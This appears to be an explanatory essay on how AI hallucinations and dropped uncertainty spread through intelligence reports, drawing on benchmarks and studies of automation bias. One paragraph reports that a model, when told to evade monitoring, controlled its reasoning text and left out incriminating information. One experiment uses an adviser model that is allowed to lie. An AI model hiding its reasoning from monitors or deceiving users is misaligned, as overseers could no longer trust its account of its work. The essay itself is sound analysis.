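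Most of this rapid progress is in how often models answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate a little above half (12 out of 21), so when it does not produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers in part. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. This may explain the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, which belongs to LFM3-1.7B. Its name suggests a very small model, which is unlikely to answer many questions correctly.

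The hallucination rate is the more relevant of these numbers for a question about a secret cargo. No model can recall a fact that was never in its training text, so a high share of correct answers does not help, and the model needs to decline to answer. An agency that chose its model by net score would pick Fable 5.2, but if it chose by hallucination rate it would pick Gemini 4 Carbon and might get fewer invented facts about ships.

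Neither percentage applies directly to intelligence work. The benchmark's questions have settled answers in reliable public sources, and nobody has planted false information for the model to find. An analyst's question may have no settled answer, and it may come with a strong hint about the answer she expects.

One of OpenAI's tests is closer to everyday use. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, has a new model respond, and checks whether the response repeats that error or contains any other. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use, because it picked conversations that had already gone wrong. A classified question could be harder or easier than the ones in the test, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates.

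The error rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per response. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, 0.8 per cent of individual claims were wrong but 5.8 per cent of responses contained a major error, according to Aigazine, an AI news site summarising OpenAI's figures. That test used prompts that resembled real conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers. If a report contained 30 claims, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of containing at least one. The same method is hard to apply to secret material, because a grader can't use the web to check claims about an intercepted message.

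### How often they misstate documents they have been given

An analyst who gives a model a manifest and an intercept is relying mostly on its reading of those documents rather than its memory. The closest well-known test of this comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Vectara gives each model a document, asks for a summary based only on that document, and uses a separate AI model to judge whether the summary contains anything the document doesn't support.

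In mid-2026 GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 9.3 per cent on this test and Claude Opus 4.7 had 12.0 per cent, according to CodingFleet, a website for AI coding tools. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both, at 5.5 per cent. These figures are second-hand and predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so current models may well do better. Even so, roughly one in ten summaries from a leading model was unsupported, although the model had been given the document, and that is a high rate for work in which one sentence can lead to a boarding.

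The summaries in Vectara's test are also easier in some ways than the analyst's task. Each covers one complete document, so the test can't show how often a model wrongly connects two unrelated ones. The test also doesn't check whether the document is true. If a smuggler declares centrifuge parts as phone chargers, a summary that says "phone chargers" would count as correct. However, a two-line intercept may be easier to summarise than a long article, so the true error rate for intelligence material could be higher or lower than the published one.

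Some newer tests look more like report writing. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. The company checks each finished piece of work against the source documents and gives it no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is close to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues wanted, but it measures how many tasks a model completes acceptably, not how many of its sentences are false. The company also runs a test that uses long, fragmented medical records. The documents in both tests are more like an intelligence file than a single article is. But papers in a legal or medical file generally concern the same client or patient, whereas the analyst doesn't know whether her two documents concern the same converters.

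### What retrieval, citations and reasoning steps leave unsolved

Developers most often reduce these errors with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This gives the model facts that were never in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. They also warn that when a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will still tend to guess, and that search does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

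In the Tolvar case, retrieval might find an invoice that describes the goods as laptop power supplies, which should settle the matter. But it might instead find an old report on the Tolvar Institute, because the name matches, and lead the model to make the wrong connection. That answer would be harder to dismiss than the original one, because a real intelligence document would appear to support the claim about a weapons programme.

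Citations make claims easier to check, especially when they link to the exact passage, but they can leave the connection between two facts unsourced. Suppose the chatbot cites the manifest after "40 frequency converters" and the intercept after "Tolvar Engineering". Both documents exist, and each contains something close to the words next to its citation. The word "which" connects the converters to the company, but neither document supports that connection, and citation systems do not normally attach a source to a relative pronoun. A reader who follows both links may become more confident in the claim because both sources are real.

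Reasoning steps are the third common remedy. They clearly help with tasks that a model can break into parts, as the letter counting shows, and they could help a model list everything that code 8504.40 covers before it settles on one product. It is less clear whether they reduce hallucination overall. CodingFleet claims that reasoning modes make hallucination two to three times as common across all the model families it compared. Yet Claude Fable 5.2's net score on Artificial Analysis' recall benchmark rises from 64 to 67 when its reasoning effort goes from high to maximum. Both results could be right if extra reasoning helps with recall but leads a model to add its own conclusions to a summary. CodingFleet's figure is too thinly documented to rely on much, but the concern is reasonable because a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make connections of its own.

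An analyst also cannot treat the model's written reasoning as a full record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning text, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence about ordinary summaries. It is still a reason to check the manifest itself rather than the model's account of reading it.

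Even a model that read both documents perfectly could not work out what the converters are for, because neither document contains the answer. It could point out that this information is missing and suggest what would supply it, such as the manufacturer's data sheet or a shipping record with Tolvar's name on it.

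## How does a wrong answer come to be read as fact?

The analyst who reads the answer about Tolvar in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it and what she asked. Later readers know neither unless someone tells them. As people copy the claim from one document to the next, they can drop the details that would make a reader doubt it, and each new document makes the claim look more authoritative.

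### One sentence in five documents

Suppose the analyst asks her question again in more neutral words and gets a more cautious answer. The answer is still wrong, because the crates hold laptop power supplies. The claim then reaches the officers who would plan a boarding.

| Document | Wording | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | "The 40 static converters could be frequency converters for uranium centrifuges, and the buyer may be Tolvar Engineering." | The ordinary products that the customs code also covers | A connection between the manifest and the message |
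| Analyst's draft | "The ship is probably carrying 40 frequency converters for uranium centrifuges. The buyer is probably Tolvar Engineering." | The fact that a model wrote it, and the question she asked | An analyst's name |
| Formatted report | "Cargo: 40 frequency converters for uranium centrifuges. Buyer: Tolvar Engineering." | "Probably", and the references to the manifest and the message | Official format, a report number and a classification marking |
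| Summary for a senior officer | "Signals intelligence indicates that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts for Tolvar." | The manifest, and the word "converters" | The name of the intelligence chief who approved it |
| Operations brief | "Cargo: nuclear weapons components." | The report number and any mention of a source | A place in a military plan |

Nobody in this chain needs to be dishonest. The draft looks like the analyst's own work because she pasted the chatbot's text into a blank page. She also changed "could be" to "probably". "Could be" is not one of Directive 203's terms for likelihood, but "probably" is and means at least 55 per cent, so she claims a probability that the chatbot never gave.

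A classification marking shows how much damage a leak could do, but a busy reader may take "secret" to mean "well sourced". A document normally takes the marking of the most secret material in it, so a claim about centrifuges can be marked secret because of an intercept in the same document that doesn't mention centrifuges.

The summary uses the words "signals intelligence indicates", but signals intelligence supported only the claim about Tolvar's interest in converters, not the claim about the cargo. The intelligence chief may have approved the wording without seeing the manifest. An operations officer who wants to question the final version has to work back through four documents, the first of which may exist only in a chat history. In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst had AI do the formatting, so perhaps nobody ever had to write out the claim and think about it.

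Doubts can also get lost when no chatbot is involved. Investigators of a US missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school found that an analyst's note had been missed between systems that weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### How often models drop the doubt

Language models also remove hedges when asked to rewrite text, as people do in the Tolvar example. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They asked for plain paraphrases, newspaper-style versions of the findings, and simple explanations of the radiology for patients. A separate model judged whether each result sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgments agreed with the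 consensus of human annotators better than a typical annotator's did.

The models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific findings they paraphrased, and of 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology sentences. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The certainty changed in up to 75 per cent of newspaper-style rewrites. Human journalists had changed it in 24 per cent of their own versions of the findings, but the comparison is rough because they had not been given the same instructions.

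Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first pass, but the change in radiology texts kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one pass and 40 per cent after five. Intelligence reports are probably closer to the radiology texts, since both are full of hedges and describe particular things that a model can't know about from training. This is a guess, because the experiment did not establish why the two kinds of text behaved differently.

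Bigger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27 per cent of the radiology sentences, against 29 per cent for Haiku. Both are older than today's leading models. When models worked on whole radiology reports, they changed only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences that the judge could match, but Belem and colleagues had not validated that version of the test against human judgements. Even at these lower rates, a long report with a hedge in nearly every paragraph could lose an important one.

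Telling a model to keep the original certainty helps somewhat. When this was combined with instructions to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, the share of newspaper-style rewrites that changed the level of certainty fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, but a commander who reads only one report could still get one that sounds too certain or not certain enough.

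*Possible or Definite?* (2026), another test of medical text, found worse results when three models summarised or revised clinical text containing diagnoses of varying certainty. The models often dropped a diagnosis. When they kept one, they preserved its level of uncertainty only 34 to 46 per cent of the time under a basic prompt, and most of the errors turned a hedged statement into a definite one. A more guarded prompt raised the rate for summaries to 56 to 63 per cent. Summaries preserved uncertainty better than revisions did, which suggests that an analyst takes a greater risk by asking a model to polish a draft than by asking it to shorten one.

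A claim can also become broader while its stated certainty stays the same. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models, for three changes: dropping a quantity such as "75 per cent of patients", moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Each change could also occur in a military report. For example, "Tolvar was looking for converters in March" could become "Tolvar is looking for converters", and "the ship may carry centrifuge parts" could become "the ship should be searched".

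For the medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad claim were nearly five times as high when a model wrote it as when an expert did. Explicitly asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds across the summaries of abstracts. Summaries by the three Claude models, however, were not significantly broader than the original abstracts, while Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70 per cent of cases. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its current size.

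No obvious technical setting prevents both broad claims and changes in certainty. Developers can lower a model's "temperature", which makes its choice of words less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest temperature cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 per cent, but Belem and colleagues found that it led models to change the certainty of claims more often, mostly by increasing it.

### Following planted errors through a chain

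These studies start with accurate text, but *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) starts with errors and tracks them through a chain of models that resembles the five documents about Tolvar. One model extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a narrative and a fourth reviews it. Each model after the first sees only the previous one's text, so the reviewer cannot check the narrative against the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first model's output. A false cost figure for Boeing, for example, could lead the second model to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise and the third to attribute it to supply chain disruption, which the reviewer might approve as sound reasoning.

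GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the sources, spotted 72 per cent of the errors in the first document but only 51 per cent in the last. A simple program that compared numbers with the filings caught more, but its rate also fell, from 92 to 67 per cent. In the last document, both missed 24 per cent of the errors. Detection fell most at the first handoff, when raw figures became calculations, and barely changed at the last, because the reviewer mostly edited. In the Tolvar case, the first handoff corresponds to the change from "static converters" to "for uranium centrifuges". Anyone can compare the first phrase with the manifest, but checking the second requires technical knowledge and documents that the analyst may not have.

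In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar tested when to check for errors. Without checks, 61 per cent of the planted errors survived to the final report. The other 39 per cent disappeared, presumably because later models left the figure out or replaced it. With a check at the end, 58 per cent survived, compared with 16 per cent when the same check followed every model. A final review can work better than this result suggests, because a supervisor can send a draft back, while nobody in the experiment could correct an error that the final check flagged.

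A wrong number in company accounts is also easier to define and check than a wrong inference about a cargo. The main chain used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well outdated. A better model might pass on fewer errors, but even a skilled reviewer couldn't check the report against the manifest without access to it.

Repeated translation damages a report in a different way. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead, in dollars. After 100, a small car received compensation and there had been an explosion. Translation through French preserved the facts much better. An intercept is normally translated once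 or twice, so the early rounds matter most. By the second round, the wrecked car in the story was only damaged.

### Curveball and the counting of reports

Circular reporting, in which one source comes to look like many, is older than language models. The best-known case involves an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans gave accounts of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them. American intelligence officers did not get to question him before the 2003 invasion.

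In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources. A presidential commission later found that Curveball had supplied virtually all the American intelligence on the laboratories. One of the other three sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator in May 2002, but his report stayed in circulation. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

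Specialists knew that one man, Curveball, was behind the many reports, so his is not a pure case of circular reporting. The commission criticised the national estimate of October 2002, a joint formal judgement by the intelligence agencies, because it did not make clear to policymakers how heavily it relied on him. The number of reports was probably most misleading for readers further along the chain, who could see that there was a lot of intelligence about the laboratories but had no easy way to count its sources. The reports also agreed with one another because the same man had told the story.

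### How retrieval can recreate the problem

The same thing could happen with Tolvar in an afternoon if analysts use a model that searches classified files. If an analyst at another headquarters asks what is known about Tolvar, the search returns the formatted report, the senior officer's summary and another agency's memo that cites the summary. The model's answer is that three documents link Tolvar to centrifuges. Once she puts this in a new report, the next search returns four documents, all based on one chatbot's guess.

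*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loop in groups of connected models. Errors spread when one model uses another's output as a premise, or when a shared memory stores an unverified claim that later searches retrieve. In later rounds, a model can repeat the error without inventing anything, and its citations would all be real.

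*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models notice that several reports are copies. Four models were given 80 false claims about invented people, which they could judge only from the reports supplied, much as they would have to judge a claim about a secret cargo. The models saw one report, three identical copies from different outlets, or three differently worded versions. Some prompts included a note that all the reports came from one story.

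| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three wordings, with the note | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

*Share of false claims that each model accepted as true.*

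The rows with different wordings are the most relevant to intelligence, because each document in a reporting chain rewrites the one before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, accepted every false claim when the wording differed. The note worked well when the copies were identical, but with different wordings Pro still accepted about a third of the claims. In another version of the test, where the models could also answer "unsure", Pro accepted 11 per cent of the claims after one report, 59 per cent after three identical copies and all of them after three differently worded versions.

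These models are at least a generation old and two are small, so current ones may handle a note about sources better. But a retrieval tool will often have no such note to give them, because the people who wrote the later documents left out where the claim came from. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which exact repetition from a single source influenced models as much as real agreement among several.

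Software can check reports for copies before they reach a model, but the simplest method, searching for shared runs of words, fails when a report has been reworded. Metales and colleagues found that a program of this kind matched 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A second program, which checked whether a report contained new names, was very good at telling model-written rewrites from independent reports. But it recognised only 17 per cent of ordinary articles that derived from the same source, perhaps because journalists add names and details of their own. Staff officers who adapt a report for a new reader may do the same.

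Public sources have the same problem before an intelligence agency uses them. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 19 per cent to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the genuine copies in a labelled sample came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. An analyst who counts articles about a shipping company may therefore count one reporter's work several times.

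### What agencies put on AI-generated products

A label could preserve the fact that a model wrote the claim, which is lost in the Tolvar chain. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, adopted such a label in 2025. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) now went around every such product, Breaking Defense reported. He said that "no human hands" took part in producing the template or sending out the product.

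Whitworth said the president, the defense secretary and combat commanders needed to understand the label, according to ExecutiveGov. He described the NGA as the first American intelligence agency to use one routinely. If he was right, the other agencies had not been doing so, even though Directive 505 had required agencies since that January to tell recipients about AI-produced data, with some exceptions.

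The NGA label is clear but narrow, because it applies only to products that no person has touched. The report on the Chinese ship would not have qualified, since an analyst put it together with a chatbot's help. The label is also a border around the page, so if an analyst copies a line from a machine-generated image report into her own assessment, the line will look like any other unless she adds a note or an endnote.

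CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said that AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The article does not mention the report's subject or any label on it. Government Executive published the same story under the same title (2026), so it is not independent confirmation, but its summary makes clear that people would remain part of the process when the new assistants arrive.

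It is less clear how much people contributed to the first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, which goes further than Defense One's account of Ellis's remarks. Even if a model wrote every word, a person could have chosen the subject, supplied the documents or approved the release. According to Whitworth, the NGA was also sending out products without human hands in 2025, so "first" may apply only to the CIA or to written reports.

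Other organisations don't necessarily follow the NGA's practice. Schuler reports that CNN found military and intelligence organisations using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. If a report has no label, an operations officer can't tell whether people wrote it or whether AI wrote it and the office that sent it doesn't use labels.

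### When official formats expose a weak claim

Someone who trains analysts might object that standard formats are more likely to expose the Tolvar error than to hide it. When the analyst tries to write the endnote that Directive 206 requires for "uranium centrifuges", she will have no document to cite. In a summary of the source base, she would have to say that the whole case rests on a customs code and one ambiguous message. In a free-form email, she could leave all of this out, and there would be no blank space for anyone to notice.

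The experiments support this argument. Singh and Pawar succeeded by checking against sources at every handoff. Metales and colleagues also gave models a table listing each report's original source, without telling them how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims backed by three copies fell from 76 to 1 per cent, but phi4's fell only from 90 to 88 per cent. The table helped only if the model used it, and the same is probably true of endnotes and human readers.

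Formats therefore work when the person who fills in the sources goes back to the originals and at least one later reader has the access and time to do the same. Like Singh and Pawar's reviewer, a supervisor who lacks clearance for the intercept can check only whether the report is consistent with itself. Directive 206 also allows an urgent military product to go out before its full sourcing is ready.

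Automation can weaken the safeguard further. A blank source field stops an analyst who has nothing to put there. If she asks a model to turn her notes into a standard report, it may fill the field with "signals intelligence and open sources", which accurately describes what she pasted in but doesn't support the claim about centrifuges. The CIA's planned assistants could help if they open each cited document and look for the claim. An assistant that only checks whether every required field is filled would approve the Tolvar report.

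## How well do people catch errors in AI-written analysis?

The analyst who gets the answer about Tolvar has the manifest open in another window. She could look up code 8504.40 in a minute, see that it covers phone chargers, and delete the centrifuges from her draft, but people in her position often don't look. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces two kinds of error.

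People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, as the analyst does if she reports centrifuge parts. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the analyst may not think to ask about Tolvar's civilian customers if the chatbot never mentions that the company register was offline.

Long before chatbots, NASA gave some flight crews electronic checklists with automated cues, as the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* recounts. The crews tended to follow the cues even when they were wrong, and they talked less with one another before deciding than crews with paper checklists did.

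Omissions are harder to study because someone has to know what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found a summary inaccurate, they complained about missing or confusing information more often than about hallucinations. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so there may be more than their comments suggest.

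People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Making analysts distrust every output would therefore cause errors too.

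### The Wharton experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people used a chatbot to answer trick questions, both online and in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could use the chatbot or ignore it.

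The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without a chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those with one got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was correct and only 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than the group without a chatbot (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

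The 80 per cent figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of themselves, and participants without it already got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the chatbot's effect, although it includes people who had a chatbot and didn't open it. In a second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice, with no time limit, got only 20 per cent of the questions right when it was wrong.

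Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their results are also consistent with people having read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the higher confidence suggests that most of them had not noticed. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a reason to stop passing on errors won't help people who need a way to notice them.

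### How a chatbot can mislead with true examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a problem that fact-checking would not catch. The two Princeton researchers asked 557 online participants to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that they rise by two. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed another set that was supposed to fit the rule, and participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

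| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (its default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the chatbot with its default behaviour became slightly more confident, but almost all of them were wrong about the rule. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, because many of those examples did not fit the pattern they had guessed.

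Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. Such a user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

probability of a rule after seeing an example ∝ probability of the example under that rule × earlier probability of the rule

Suppose the numbers go up to 100. There are 48 sets of three even numbers that rise by two, and 125,000 sets of three even numbers in any order, with repeats allowed. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that fit the true rule, it is about 2,600 times as likely to show 8-10-12 when the rule is "even numbers rising by two" as when the rule is "all even". A user who guessed "rising by two" and believes the chatbot picks this way should therefore become much more confident. But if it picked 8-10-12 because of her guess, it would have shown her the same kind of set under either rule, so the example is not evidence for either. Batista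 and Griffiths prove that the probability such users assign to each rule, averaged over many of them, stays where it was before the conversation, while each user grows more certain.

The experiment supports this account only in part. People were not significantly more likely to find the rule when the examples were chosen to contradict their guesses than when they were chosen to confirm them, so agreement is not the only obstacle. Even with random examples, about 70 per cent of people failed. The effect on confidence, a gap of 62 points, is much clearer. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, but far too few to explain that gap.

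An analyst could make the same mistake by asking a model for evidence that Tolvar buys centrifuge parts. The model might return five real documents that fit the theory and leave out the orders from a phone company. She could check every citation, find no errors, and become more confident in a false conclusion.

### Doctors, financial analysts and army cadets

Doctors can also be misled in their own field by wrong advice labelled as AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the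 most experienced. The system was simulated, so the experiment does not measure how often a real tool would mislead radiologists.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a study of 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who worked without it. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the trial did not include planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

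Financial analysts' work is closer to intelligence analysis, since they combine incomplete sources into a forecast. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used the 2023 launch of an AI platform by the data company FactSet as a natural experiment. Analysts who adopted the platform drew on 40 per cent more sources and covered 34 per cent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent. Xue and colleagues attribute the rise to the difficulty of combining so much varied information, especially for overloaded analysts. If they are right, using a model can make analysis worse even when the model does not hallucinate.

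Kahn and colleagues offer the most direct military evidence, and it is more encouraging. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to answer, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries.

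In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they had learned that it had been extensively tested.

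The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the experiment, which did not train anyone. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' education explains the difference, but people who get into West Point may differ from other students in many ways. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were better at resisting bad AI advice, but both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

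### Pfaff's argument about analytic thinking

All these experiments test what happens after a machine gives an answer. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that AI starts to influence intelligence analysts before that. Deborah Pfaff is an associate professor of research at the US National Intelligence University. Her four-page research note, published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives her own view.

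She argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, or gave it faster, and left the reasoning to people. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses, summaries and explanations, so it can shape how analysts understand a problem before they weigh any evidence. For example, once a chatbot has described Tolvar's converters as possible centrifuge parts, analysts may start by asking how strong the weapons case is, when they should be asking what the converters are.

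Pfaff expects several kinds of harm. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and busy ones may accept it uncritically. Junior staff may lose the discussions with mentors that teach them judgement. Analysts who all use similar tools may settle on the same mainstream interpretation, although good tradecraft depends on dissent. The analyst's job would shift from interpreting the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it.

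The note rests mainly on theory. Its references include a 2010 review of how people use automation, a study of intelligence work as a social process, and Edwin Hutchins's work on how thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings. Pfaff presents no experiment with analysts, no interviews and no case of a report that went wrong. She also supports her claim that AI cannot think by citing language models' answers when asked whether they can reason. Those answers are poor evidence because a model's description of itself is predicted text, like the rest of its output.

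Experiments she does not discuss give her argument some support. The Wharton results fit her worry about authoritative text, and the Princeton results show one way a chatbot can narrow a search for explanations. The evidence on conformity is mixed. An Air Force Research Laboratory paper described by Washington Technology warns that language models can make their users' thinking more alike, but Xue and colleagues found that AI broadened the range of topics in financial analysts' reports. Her claim about the loss of mentoring is plausible, but it is the only one of the four that no experiment here tests.

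### Is a human in the loop a meaningful safeguard?

Militaries often respond to such worries by promising that a person will review the machine's output, known as having a "human in the loop". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says this is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because a model may draw on thousands of data points, too many for a person to sift through to check whether the output is wrong.

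Khlaaf describes a reviewer who cannot check the analysis, which is a different problem from automation bias. Most participants in the experiments could have checked, but either didn't or checked badly. Her reason doesn't apply to the Tolvar answer, which came from two short documents. It applies much better to a tool that searches a whole classified archive. Even then, a reviewer can ask which documents support the claim about centrifuges and read only those, though this won't reveal a contrary document that the model left out.

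Khlaaf's claim is right as she words it, because review can fail even when checking is easy. But it is more useful to know what makes review work better.

#### Warnings and accuracy feedback

A warning is the easiest remedy, but it seems weak on its own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told students that their AI adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it was either always right or always wrong, and in the fifth it argued against the student's original answer. Only some of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

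| Experiment | Persuaded by an adviser that had been right four times | Persuaded by an adviser that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1: with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2: without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3: with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3: without feedback | 38% | 48% |

*Share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation.*

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. The most striking result came from Experiment 3, where the last question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence. The adviser had already misled the students four times, but it still persuaded nearly half of them to give up their correct answer. The warning wasn't enough to prevent this, and because everyone saw it, the experiments can't show whether it helped a little.

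The students could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. Across the first two experiments, in their first conversation, before the adviser had any record, they accepted its answer 84 per cent of the time when it was true and 57 per cent when it was false. In experiment 2, they also rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong more often than the consistently right one, yet followed both equally. Some students may have had doubts but not acted on them.

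Feedback made a large difference, but intelligence analysts seldom get it so quickly. The public still doesn't know what the Chinese ship was carrying, and the analyst who wrote that report may not know either. Agencies could give analysts feedback in training by using old cases with known outcomes, but what analysts learned about one model might not apply to its replacement.

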